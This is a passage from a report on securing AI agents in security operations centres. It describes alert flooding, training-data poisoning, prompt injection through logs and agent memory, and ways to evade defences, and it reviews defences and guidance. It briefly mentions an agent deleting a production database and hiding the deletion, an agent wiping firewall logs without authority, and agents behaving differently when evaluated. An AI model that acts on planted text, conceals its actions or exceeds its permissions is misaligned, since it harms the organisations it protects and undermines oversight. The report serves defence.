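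An agent can investigate many alerts at once, so it is harder to flood than a team of people, although Golinelli and colleagues found that false leads slow it down too. If the agent closes 90% of the false alerts by itself, the attacker needs to create 150 an hour for 15 to reach the analysts. But automatic closure reduces the analysts' work this much only if nobody reviews what the agent closes, which exposes the SOC to manipulated verdicts. A SOC that gives up automatic closure for that reason becomes easier to flood.

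Measured evidence of deliberate flooding in 2025 and 2026 is hard to find. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach of the US retailer Target, where warnings were lost among ordinary alerts rather than a deliberate flood. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) analyses 16.9 million SOC alerts, of which about 73,000 came from employees' use of AI tools. These AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026; 94.1% of them were noise and 0.02%, or about 15, were real attacks. The article appears to be a security vendor's account of its own customers, and it describes no attacker trying to create noise. It does show that harmless activity can fill queues with alarming alerts, among which a deliberate flood could go unnoticed.

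### Should a person approve what an agent does?

In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace industry, calls it a fallacy to rely on a person to review an agent that handles thousands of data points a second. He thinks reviewers cannot keep up and become a rubber stamp, which slows the work and creates a false sense of security. He would rather have people audit the rules that govern an agent than approve its individual decisions.

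*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper that has not been peer reviewed, recommends reserving analyst approval for actions with serious consequences, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account, and automating only low-risk ones. An action gate, a check outside the model, could hold a serious action until someone approves it. The paper also advises against closing alerts automatically unless the model's confidence is high, but this offers limited protection because a manipulated model can be wrong with high confidence.

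The two positions overlap. Tidwell also wants explicit approval of every recommendation from a newly introduced agent, and a supervisor's confirmation when an established one attempts something unusual. Neither side offers data. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how a system's presentation of its confidence affects analysts' decisions to escalate an alert.

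The evidence supports the critics on routine verdicts. A SOC that shows its analysts hundreds of "harmless" verdicts a day and relies on them to find the manipulated ones will probably miss many. But analysts don't simply approve whatever the AI decides. Those in Microsoft's trial still caught 54% of the emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, and those in the university's SOC often overruled the AI.

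The case for having analysts approve rare, consequential actions is plausible but mostly untested. The closest evidence comes from Microsoft's trial, where analysts missed about half of the false "malicious" verdicts. An approver who checks only whether the threat is real might therefore let many harmful responses through. But approvers can also consider what an action would disrupt. In the earlier example, they could refuse to block the hotel's address even if they were sure the login attempts were hostile.

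Approval is also manageable only while requests are few. If a SOC gets 20 requests a day and spends five minutes on each, approval takes less than two hours. An attacker who can trigger 400 requests creates more than 33 hours of work, and the approvers then face the same pressure as analysts with a flooded queue to let things pass with little scrutiny.

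## Which technical defences work, and how well?

Analysts miss some manipulated verdicts, and approvers who are flooded with requests have little time for each one, so technical defences have to stop more attacks before they reach a person. Defenders can screen the data a detector learns from, remove hostile text from an agent's input and restrict what the agent can do. Several of these measures do well in experiments, but researchers have tested few of them against an attacker who knows how they work.

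### Screening training data

A SOC or vendor can record where each training example came from and who could have changed it (its provenance), and limit how many examples it accepts from any one source. The attacker in the malware experiment by Severi and colleagues planted 6,000 files, which would require 300 accounts if a vendor accepted at most 20 files from each. The limit would discard samples from honest researchers who submit thousands, and it would do little if accounts were free to create. Digital signatures on stored examples can expose later tampering by an intruder, but an example may already have been misleading when it was signed.

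Outlier removal discards training examples that look unlike the rest. In Severi and colleagues' experiment, screening caught the crude poisoning but missed most of the files that imitated common harmless programs. But a new kind of malware also looks unlike the rest, so the filter may remove the samples most useful for training the detector.

Robust statistics limit how far a few false values can move a result. Suppose a company learns what is normal from 21 similar servers that each receive 100 connections an hour, and an intruder raises five of them to 129. The average rises to about 107, but the median, the middle value, stays at 100. The intruder would have to raise 11 servers to move it. Rubinstein and colleagues used medians in their defence against chaff. But a median-based detector also misses a real change until that change reaches most of the servers.

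The median helps much less when the attacker influences most of the data. In the earlier example of gradual poisoning, the attacker kept one server's traffic 29 connections above normal and could double it after 25 days. Suppose the detector instead takes the median of the last 21 days as normal. Normal stays at 100 for ten days, but after the eleventh day most days in the window include the attacker's traffic, and normal jumps to 129. The attacker then repeats the process from the new level and can double the traffic after 33 days, so the median delays the attacker by eight days.

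Slower retraining also gives a SOC time to find corrupted data before a detector learns from it. The SOC could hold new data for 30 days, for example, and remove an intruder's records if it discovers the intrusion in that time. The detector would then always be a month behind, and an intruder who stayed hidden for longer would still influence it. Zhang and colleagues suggest weekly updates for fairly stable industrial equipment and daily updates for office networks that change quickly.

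A trusted test set can catch damage that the other measures miss. Suppose a SOC keeps 500 attacks that its analysts have verified and never trains on them. If the current detector catches 480 and a newly trained one catches 430, the SOC keeps the current one and investigates. The same test works on the server whose traffic crept upwards, because the old detector would flag 200 connections an hour and the new one would not. Zhang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a similar procedure for their own system, in which a new model first runs on recent telemetry without controlling anything. If it does badly on known attacks and known harmless activity, it stays out of use and the system falls back on more cautious behaviour.

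The test set can reveal only errors on the kinds of cases it contains. It would miss a backdoor unless one of the 500 attacks carried the attacker's pattern, and would miss a targeted attack on a case it doesn't include. It also becomes outdated, and verifying new attacks by hand takes analysts away from live alerts.

### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

For live inputs, most prompt-injection filters look for suspicious wording, and those that Shah tried on cloud logs missed nearly all the attacks. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which finds every part of the telemetry that an outsider can write to and replaces the text there before the agent reads it, without trying to detect whether the text is hostile.

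This is possible because applications write most log entries to a fixed pattern. An entry for a failed login might always contain a time, an error code and a username, of which the visitor supplies only the username. AIOpsShield learns these patterns before the agent goes into service:

1. A program explores the application and lists the places that accept input. The defenders can add any that it missed.
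2. The program sends faulty requests that contain a unique marker word in every field it can change.
3. It searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including versions with different capitals or a common encoding. The marker shows which fields an outsider can fill.
4. For each kind of entry that contains the marker, a language model writes a template that splits the entry into labelled fields. Ordinary software can do most of this for data in a strict format.

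Real attackers use more unusual text than a marker word, so the researchers replace the marker with five random strings and check that the template still works. If it fails, the language model generates another. This stage includes no text from attackers, so an outsider cannot influence the templates.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks each piece of telemetry the agent requests. If an entry matches a template, it replaces the outsider's text with a neutral name such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still tell when two entries involve the same user. Analysts can still read the original logs.

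In the login example, the guesser's note about the security team's approval would become "User#12", so the agent would never read it. The agent would still see the time, the result and the sender's address.

The researchers set up AIOpsShield on their three demonstration applications, which needed 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. The defence cut the success rate of their attacks from 90% to zero. By comparison, the best defence in *Poisoning the Watchtower* only roughly halved the success rate of the strongest messages.

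AIOpsShield hardly affected normal work in a separate test. An agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with it and 18 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the agent failed every run on five of the 12 tasks with or without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not have shown a drop in performance. All 12 tasks involved either an unregistered database user or a wrongly set network port, and an agent can diagnose both faults without knowing what visitors typed.

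### What a security team would lose

Outsiders' text matters much more in a SOC, because it often contains the attack itself. A database injection attempt is text in a web request, so replacing that text would hide the attack as well as any message to the agent. The consistent names would let the login agent count 40 different accounts, but not detect that the usernames followed the order of a leaked staff list. An email or a script is almost entirely the sender's text, so replacing it would leave little to investigate.

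A SOC could recover some of this evidence by having ordinary software examine the text first. The software could report to the agent that a username belongs to a current employee or that a request matches a known attack rule, without passing on the text itself. The agent would then receive only the facts the software was written to extract. Pasquini and colleagues did not test this approach.

AIOpsShield also depends on a thorough setup. If the company adds a page after setup and nobody repeats the search, text from that page may reach the agent unchanged. Some entries are too irregular for a template to match. The researchers also recommend checking the generated templates by hand because they cannot guarantee that they are all correct. They argue that defenders have the advantage because, unlike most attackers, they can read the application's code. This is reasonable for software the company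 wrote itself, but attackers can also study open-source applications.

The defence covers only telemetry, so it would not stop a false entry in the agent's memory or a malicious tool that the agent uses. An attacker could also mislead the agent without any text, for instance by overloading one part of a site so that a different fault appears to be the cause.

### Comparing independent signals

Checking one source of evidence against another can expose false records as well as false text. In the earlier example, an intruder copied 5,000 documents from a file server while the server sent records from a quiet night to the SIEM. A network sensor outside the server would still measure the documents leaving. The mismatch between the sensor's data and the server's records can raise an alert, even though each looks normal alone.

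To avoid this, the intruder has to control both sources or make the server's records explain the traffic, perhaps by forging a record of a scheduled backup. Sources also disagree for harmless reasons, such as lost data or clocks set differently, so defenders have to tolerate small differences. An intruder who copies data slowly enough may stay within that tolerance.

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), which applies this kind of check to an automated defender. C-MADF learns from past telemetry which events tend to cause others. It would flag heavy traffic from a computer as inconsistent with those relationships if no program activity matched it.

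C-MADF also uses these relationships to decide which steps may follow which in an investigation. It must gather evidence before it responds to an alert. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning then choose among the permitted steps. One earns rewards for stopping threats, and the other for demanding evidence and avoiding unnecessary disruption. If they disagree strongly, or if the explanation's quality score is too low, a person decides.

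In the test on recorded attacks described earlier, removing C-MADF's causal model raised its false-positive rate from 1.8% to 59.4%. The rate was 21.2% without the cautious agent and 25.1% without the threat-seeking agent. Recall stayed at about 96% to 97% throughout. Without the causal model, C-MADF's false-positive rate was several times that of any of the three earlier systems in the test. This shows how heavily C-MADF depends on its causal model, but it doesn't show that other systems need one.

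Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on wrong steps. If at most a share ρ of steps follow a relationship that is not truly causal, then:

average number of wrong steps ≤ ρ × number of steps

If ρ is 2% and each investigation takes ten steps, this allows one wrong step in every five investigations. But a defender does not know ρ, and an attacker who poisons the past telemetry can increase it. The researchers acknowledge that the proof also depends on the quality of the learned model.

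They also assume that the attacker cannot alter C-MADF and that at least one source of telemetry remains trustworthy. If the two agents have the same blind spot, they may agree on a wrong answer and never call a person. All the results come from one laboratory dataset. A chart's caption refers to tampered telemetry, but the description of the experiment doesn't mention any tampering, so the figures are weak evidence that C-MADF resists tampering.

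### Restricting what an agent may do after reading untrusted text

Some designs assume that an attacker's text will deceive the model, so they limit what the agent can do afterwards. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they describe six design patterns for agents with narrower tasks.

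| Pattern | Restriction | What the agent loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | It cannot investigate further | Influence the choice through the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before reading outside data | It cannot change course after a discovery | Alter the content that the planned actions use |
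| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one item and return a restricted answer | It cannot do tasks that don't split into separate items | Get the attacker's own item misclassified |
| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | The model with tools cannot reason about the text | Corrupt the reading model's answer |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the data arrives | It must know the data's format in advance | Alter the values that the program handles |
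| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer may ignore details of the request | Influence the steps before the removal |

The dual-model pattern can also hide the reading model's answer from the model with tools. If the reading model finds an email address in a document, for example, ordinary software stores the address under a label, and the model with tools can issue a command to send a message to that label without seeing the address. An instruction hidden in the document therefore never reaches the model that could act on it, although the address may still be false.

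An agent that follows a fixed plan can still do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has committed to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted message could cause it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

Investigations are hard to fit into these patterns because an analyst usually chooses each search based on the results of the last one. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if an agent answers questions from a database but its model never sees the query results, the model cannot check whether they answer the question. In the login example, a fixed plan could check for successful logins, look up the address and query the staff laptops. If the laptop query turned up an unfamiliar program, the agent could not investigate it until a person or a separate process approved a new plan.

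The researchers described ten applications of their patterns and discussed the usefulness and security of each, but measured neither. CaMeL has some measured support. It separates the two models and has the one with tools write a program in advance. Its software also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, with comparable performance on normal tasks.

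*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that developers using CaMeL must describe the format of every tool's output before the agent starts work, because the model has to write code to handle that output before seeing any. The paper presents this as a modest, one-time job, but it may be a larger one in a SOC that collects logs from dozens of products, whose formats can change with an update.

These patterns protect an agent's actions better than its verdicts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for invoices by having a separate model read each file. A malicious file can at worst get itself marked as an invoice. In a SOC, however, an attacker may only want one record marked harmless. The separation stops that record from corrupting the verdicts on others or triggering a harmful command, but the SOC still misses the attack.

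### Limiting and reversing actions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that investigates logins needs to search the SIEM but not to delete data. If it lacks permission to delete, a planted message cannot make it do so. The drawback is that a person or another system has to do the work the agent isn't permitted to do. Least privilege also doesn't prevent misuse of permissions the agent needs, as when Mandiant's testers had an assistant copy code to an approved site.

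Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that run networks and cloud services. They recommend separating tools that read information from tools that change something, and the right to propose a change from the right to make it, so that an agent can draft a new firewall rule but not install it. An agent with more authority needs stronger evidence for its actions and stricter checks that it cannot bypass. They find fairly strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change systems themselves.

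An action gate applies such checks outside the model. For our login agent, the gate could refuse to block any address that the company's own staff had used in the past hour, limit the agent to 20 blocks a day and send anything else to a person. This would stop one manipulated verdict from cutting off the hotel. It would also delay some justified blocks, and an attacker could use up the day's 20 before starting the real attack. The gate needs accurate records to work, so they must come from a source the attacker cannot alter.

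A gate that checks only disruptive actions doesn't stop an attacker who wants the agent to do nothing, so the gate should also check alert closures. For example, before the agent closes an alert as a routine scan, the gate can check the address against the scanner team's list. This adds work when the list is incomplete, and many alerts have no such list to check.

Badlani and Bansal (2026), in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, propose deciding which actions should wait for a person by how hard each is to undo. They would let software look up threat intelligence and draft detection rules, and leave people to isolate production computers or delete data. They warn that waiting is also risky, citing a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first computer they broke into.

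The same action can be easy to undo in one company and hard in another. Badlani and Bansal, security staff at two software companies, note that cancelling someone's credentials matters little if the system issues new ones automatically, but the person may lose two working days if they have to file a request. A SOC therefore has to review its list as its systems change. Badlani and Bansal base their proposal on experience and report no experiment comparing it with other rules.

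They would also start an agent in "shadow mode", in which it makes recommendations without acting on them. Once it is accurate enough on one type of alert, the SOC would let it act on that type alone. This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but it gives little protection against attackers who wait to mislead the agent until it has authority to act.

Rollback, which restores a system to its state before a change, reduces the harm from a wrong action that gets through. In the hotel example, 200 salespeople lost 800 working hours to a four-hour block. If blocks expired after 15 minutes unless an analyst renewed them, the salespeople would lose 50 hours to one false block. But an attacker who triggered 16 blocks would still cause 800 lost hours, so the gate also has to limit how often the agent can repeat an action.

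Rollback cannot undo all harm. Restoring a server's settings does not recover data that someone copied while the settings were weakened, or sales lost during an outage. A rollback can also be the harmful action itself. One of the false repairs in the AIOpsDoom experiments was a return to an older software version with known flaws. The safest state to restore is the exact one that the system recorded just before the agent's change, because neither the agent nor the attacker can choose it.

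### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops every attack in a fixed test may fail when an attacker studies it and adapts the attack. Screening, for example, failed against Severi and colleagues' stealthier poisoning. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* notes that defences based on prompts or further training remain vulnerable to such adaptive attacks.

In an adaptive test, the tester gets a description of the defence and a fixed number of attempts, and can revise the attack after each failure. The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one message to succeed and can reuse it until someone notices.

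Pasquini and colleagues tested AIOpsShield by repeating their original attacks, so the test was not adaptive. An adaptive tester would look for an input that the setup had missed, or a way to cause misleading errors without any message. For C-MADF, the tester would forge host records that agreed with the network traffic.

Even if a thorough adaptive test fails to break a defence, a better attacker might succeed. Strict permissions are easier to trust in this respect. If an agent has no tool that can delete data, defenders do not have to test every message that might cause it to delete data.

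### When two defences share a weakness

Organisations often combine defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a filter misses 12% of attacks and an action gate misses 10%. Multiplying the two gives 1.2%, but only if the gate is no more likely to fail on the attacks that the filter missed than on any others. The correct calculation is:

share that passes both = share that passes the filter × share of those that also passes the gate

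The table applies this to 1,000 attacks, of which 120 pass the filter. On its own, the gate would miss 100 of the 1,000 in every row.

| How the failures overlap | Attacks that pass both | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 12 | 1.2% |
| The gate misses half of those that pass the filter | 60 | 6% |
| Everything that deceives the gate also deceives the filter | 100 | 10% |

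In the last row, the filter adds nothing, because the gate alone would also have missed 10%. This could happen if the gate were a second language model that read the agent's report. A convincing story about an approved scanner might pass the filter because it contains no instruction, then pass the gate because the agent's report repeats it. A gate that looks up the address in the scanner team's own list would be much less likely to fail on the same story.

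The security team can measure the overlap by testing the gate on the attacks that got past the filter. Testing each defence separately on all 1,000 attacks would not reveal the overlap, because the results would be the same 12% and 10% in every row of the table.

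## What do transparency and active governance add?

Some manipulated verdicts will get past every filter and action gate, so a SOC also has to find them afterwards and undo their effects. To do that, it needs records of where its data came from, which model version was running, what evidence each verdict was based on, what the agent did and how often the agent is wrong. Transparency in a SOC means keeping these records and letting the right people see them. Active governance means continually using them to test the agent, correct it and, if necessary, stop it.

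### Tracing one wrongly closed alert

In an earlier example, on 1 March a password guesser got an agent to save a false note that a hostile address belonged to the company's approved scanner. On 12 April the agent relied on that note to close an alert about 300 wrong passwords. Suppose that on 20 April an employee reports a login she did not make, and it came from the same address.

An analyst searches for the address and finds the closed alert. The action log shows that the agent closed it at 2:16 a.m. and that nobody reviewed it. The evidence record lists what the agent retrieved before its verdict: the login records, the laptop checks and one note from its memory. The note's provenance traces it to the browser line of a web request that the address under investigation sent on 1 March.

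The analyst still doesn't know whether the note caused the mistake. Because the SOC recorded the model's version and instructions, he can run the 12 April alert again, with and without the note. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, so he runs the alert 20 times each way. If the agent closes the alert in 18 runs with the note and in one without it, the note was almost certainly responsible. If the vendor had since withdrawn that version of the model, the test would reveal little about what happened on 12 April.

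He then searches the evidence records for every verdict that drew on the note or its later copy. He finds three more wrongly closed alerts, reopens all four and deletes both notes. The detector may also have learned from these verdicts. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* recommends that SOCs record the source and quality of training labels and bar automatic retraining, so that they can remove bad labels before the next update. Without the evidence records, the analyst could reopen the first alert, but the note would stay in memory and cause the same mistake again.

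Error rates might have exposed the problem before the employee did if the SOC had broken them down by the reason for closing each alert. Suppose the agent closed 5,000 alerts that month and was wrong about ten, or 0.2%. It closed only 20 of them as scans because of a note in memory, but it was wrong about four of those, or 20%. The overall rate looks excellent despite the attack. Rechecking a random tenth of all closed alerts would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of those four, so the SOC would have to sample small groups more heavily.

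### Explanations that repeat the attacker's story

Asking the agent why it had closed the alert would have helped much less. It would probably have answered that the address belonged to the approved scanner and that no login had succeeded. That answer would accurately reflect what the agent had read, but it would repeat the account the attacker had planted.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a similar example from finance. It is by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads work on agents at OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance. In the example, an assistant tells an employee that it has verified the policy requirements, so a supplier payment is safe. A poisoned entry in the assistant's memory had influenced that check, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment.

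Explanations of a detector's score have the same weakness. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* warns that attackers can produce patterns that lead to reassuring explanations for malicious activity. It suggests pairing each explanation with a check that could prove the verdict wrong. For the closed alert, that check might be looking up the address in the scanner team's list, which would have taken a minute and exposed the false note.

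Another response is to show the raw evidence. The agencies recommend that agents cite sources for the key parts of an answer, and that logs record which tools an agent used and what it retrieved. The log is harder to fake because ordinary software can write it, whereas a language model may cite a record it never opened. In *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, Velida describes a hobby project in which a chat agent answers questions about his own health data and the screen lists the tools it called for each answer. He points out that an answer about the data is probably invented if the agent called no tools to produce it.

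But a citation can point to a genuine record with false contents, such as the scanner note. The display would therefore also have to show who wrote the text. Velida quotes OWASP's advice to give people a plain-language risk summary that is not written by the model. In a SOC, this could be a fixed warning that appears whenever a verdict depends on text from the address under investigation.

### How much to disclose

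Attackers can use detailed disclosures too. If a vendor reports that its agent misses 2% of malicious emails with attachments and 30% of those with only a link, attackers learn to send links. But customers need the same figures to decide which emails their analysts should check by hand.

A vendor could publish the overall rate, give customers the breakdown and reserve the full records for investigators. This offers limited protection because an attacker can become a customer or steal a customer's documents. Secrecy is most useful for things a SOC can change quickly, such as this week's alert threshold. It is a poor defence for a lasting weakness in a widely sold product because outsiders can study the product, as Skylight did with Cylance.

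### Keeping logs that nobody can quietly change

A log is only useful in an investigation if neither an intruder nor the agent could have altered it unnoticed. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch to every computer and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee has no right to delete logs. The agencies advise organisations to run agents where they cannot write to logs, which means separate software has to record the agents' actions. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

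NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance led by the US National Security Agency, recommends keeping the history of training data in a cryptographically signed record to which people can add entries but not change old ones. One common way to build such a record is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from some content, and even a tiny change to the content produces a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

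*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41's hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the SOC has to copy the latest hash regularly to a system the intruder cannot reach.

This protects an entry only after software has written it, so the browser line of 1 March would be stored in the chain exactly as the guesser sent it. An intact log can also mislead investigators about who acted. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's excessive permissions to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

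Another difficulty, the agencies warn, is that agents' long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find. If a SOC searches these logs with a language model, any attacker's text in them has a second chance to mislead a model.

An agent's own account of its actions is no substitute for independent monitoring. Sotiropoulos cites a case in which a programming agent made by Replit deleted a production database and, according to the company's chief executive, then hid the deletion. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that people can compare the results with the agent's reports.

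### What active governance involves

Good records help only if people read them and have the authority to act on them. The table shows how a SOC could divide this work for the login agent.

| Continuing task | What it could mean for the login agent |
|---|---|
| Named owner | One manager answers for the agent's mistakes and approves any change to its access |
| Limits on autonomy | The agent closes only duplicate alerts; the owner widens or narrows this according to measured errors |
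| Adversarial tests | Testers plant false notes and log messages after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools |
| Monitoring for drift | The team compares closures by reason, and results on a trusted test set, with those of previous months |
| Authority to suspend | The analyst on duty can stop the agent closing alerts without waiting for the owner |
| Practised recovery | The team regularly traces a planted mistake, removes its effects and restores the agent |

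The team needs to practise suspending an agent because doing so can leave analysts with more alerts than they can handle. Suppose the agent closes 90 alerts an hour and passes 24 to analysts, who can handle 30. If the SOC switches the agent off, all 114 reach the analysts and the backlog grows by 84 an hour, or 672 over an eight-hour shift. A narrower suspension, such as forbidding the agent to close alerts based on its memory, might deal with the scanner note while letting the agent continue most of its work.

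The agencies also recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. These could limit the damage while the agent's owner is asleep. But an attacker who knows what triggers the restriction could set it off on purpose and flood analysts with alerts, so the fallback also has to work under attack.

For recovery, *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* proposes treating a serious model error like any other security incident. The SOC works out whether missing data, drift or an attacker caused the error. Meanwhile, it reduces the agent's autonomy or falls back on fixed rules, and gives analysts a short notice of what happened. Before restoring the agent, it replays a set of past incidents and recent traffic to verify the fix.

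One warning sign the paper proposes is a sudden rise in how often analysts overrule the model. This sign would not have exposed the scanner note, because the agent closed the alerts and no analyst saw them. The paper reports no tests of these steps.

### The May 2026 guidance on agentic AI

The named owner, the gradual increase in autonomy and the practised recovery resemble measures in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published in May 2026. It covers five kinds of risk: excessive privileges, insecure design, unexpected behaviour, the connections between agents and tools, and difficulty establishing what caused an action. Its recommendations are ordered by the stages of a system's life.

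At the design stage, the agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the access its task requires, and to define control flows that the agent cannot leave. Developers should also test the agent in an isolated environment and have red teams probe it for weaknesses. Because agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, the agencies recommend varying the tools, the degree of autonomy and the timing of tests.

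An organisation should then deploy the agent in stages, with little access at first, and take away autonomy after failures. If the agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. The organisation should monitor the agent's tool calls, memory use and internal processes as well as its final output. It should also check the agent's permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the system granted at start-up and never reconsidered.

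The agencies want a person to approve actions for which a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes.

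Requiring approval from several agents may not prevent the closure if they all read the same false scanner note. The agencies also recommend filters for prompt injection, though only as a partial measure, and the filters that Shah and Pasquini and colleagues tested on logs missed nearly every planted message. The agencies' advice to confirm critical parts of an output against multiple sources is a better safeguard against the scanner note, as long as the sources are independent. The agencies give no specific advice on who may write to an agent's memory or how long an entry should last.

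The guidance's central rule, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, is hard to apply in a SOC. Closing a false alert is low-risk but closing a real one is dangerous, and the organisation is using the agent to tell them apart. The guidance also makes dozens of recommendations without ranking them by cost or importance, so it gives a small team little help deciding where to start.

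The agencies acknowledge that the field is immature. They write that existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions, leaving gaps that make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until the field matures, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency.

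### The May 2025 guidance on data

Five of the same agencies and the FBI wrote the 2025 guidance, which covers the data behind AI systems and does not discuss agents or prompt injection. It addresses data poisoning, which the later document mentions only briefly. Besides the signed record, it recommends verifying datasets before use, storing their hashes and requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material.

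NSA describes two cheap ways to poison public data, one of which uses expired web addresses. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents. Anyone who buys an expired address from the list can change what later users receive. NSA estimates that controlling enough of a dataset to poison it costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the people who compiled the list stored a hash of each page, users can detect the change and discard the page.

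The other method is to edit a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot includes the false text before anyone corrects it. According to an analysis that NSA cites, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A SOC that imports a public threat intelligence feed at midnight could have a similar problem with entries that appear at 11:55 p.m. Holding new entries for a day would give others time to correct them but would also delay genuine warnings.

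The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This is doubtful protection for a language model, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the amount of clean text.

NSA also advises that gradual changes in a model's performance probably mean ordinary drift, while abrupt ones probably mean an attack. A team that relied on this rule would miss attacks that cause no abrupt change. The boiling-frog attack on network detectors worked because it was gradual, and the backdoor in the malware classifier hardly changed the classifier's ordinary performance.

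### OWASP's ten risks for agents

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a list of the top ten security risks for applications built on agents. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to it, and the reviewers included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The table applies the ten risks to a SOC.

| Risk | How it could appear in a SOC |
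|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text in an email makes the agent pursue the attacker's aim |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool to isolate a healthy server |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker acts through credentials that the agent holds |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tampered plug-in changes what the agent does |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a harmful script it found or wrote |
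| Memory and context poisoning | A false note clears a hostile address |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges a message from one agent to another |
| Cascading failures | Several agents act on one false alert |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades an analyst to approve a harmful action |
| Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent works against its purpose |

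Sotiropoulos illustrates cascading failures with an example from cyber defence. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, perhaps because someone injected a false alert. Other agents act on its alert and run playbooks that isolate networks and shut down services. A company that checks each agent separately might find no fault in the later ones, since each responded correctly to the alert it received.

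The list gives more prominence to attacks on memory and on people's trust than either set of government guidance does. Because it is about agents, it has no entry for disguising malware from a conventional detector or for poisoning that detector's training data. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications includes data and model poisoning. The ten categories also overlap. The scanner note is memory poisoning, but it would become trust exploitation if the agent repeated the claim to an analyst.

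Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) argue in their launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that these risks are not theoretical, and they link most of them to incidents. Some of those incidents are weaker evidence than the announcement suggests. It cites Amazon Q as a case of agents using legitimate tools destructively, but AWS reported that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from working.

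### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

All three documents are voluntary, but the European Union's 2024 AI Act is legally binding. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, and to inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not name indirect prompt injection, but its reference to such inputs plausibly covers it.

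The same article requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which is a limited form of published error rate. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. Under other articles, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months would easily cover the seven weeks between the false scanner note and its discovery.

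Most SOC tools probably fall outside Article 15. The Act counts AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products or has a listed use. The list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas and electricity supply, but the Act's introductory recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. An intrusion detector at a power company would therefore not qualify on that ground, though a system that also controlled the plant's physical safety equipment might. A tool that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour might also qualify, since that is another listed use.

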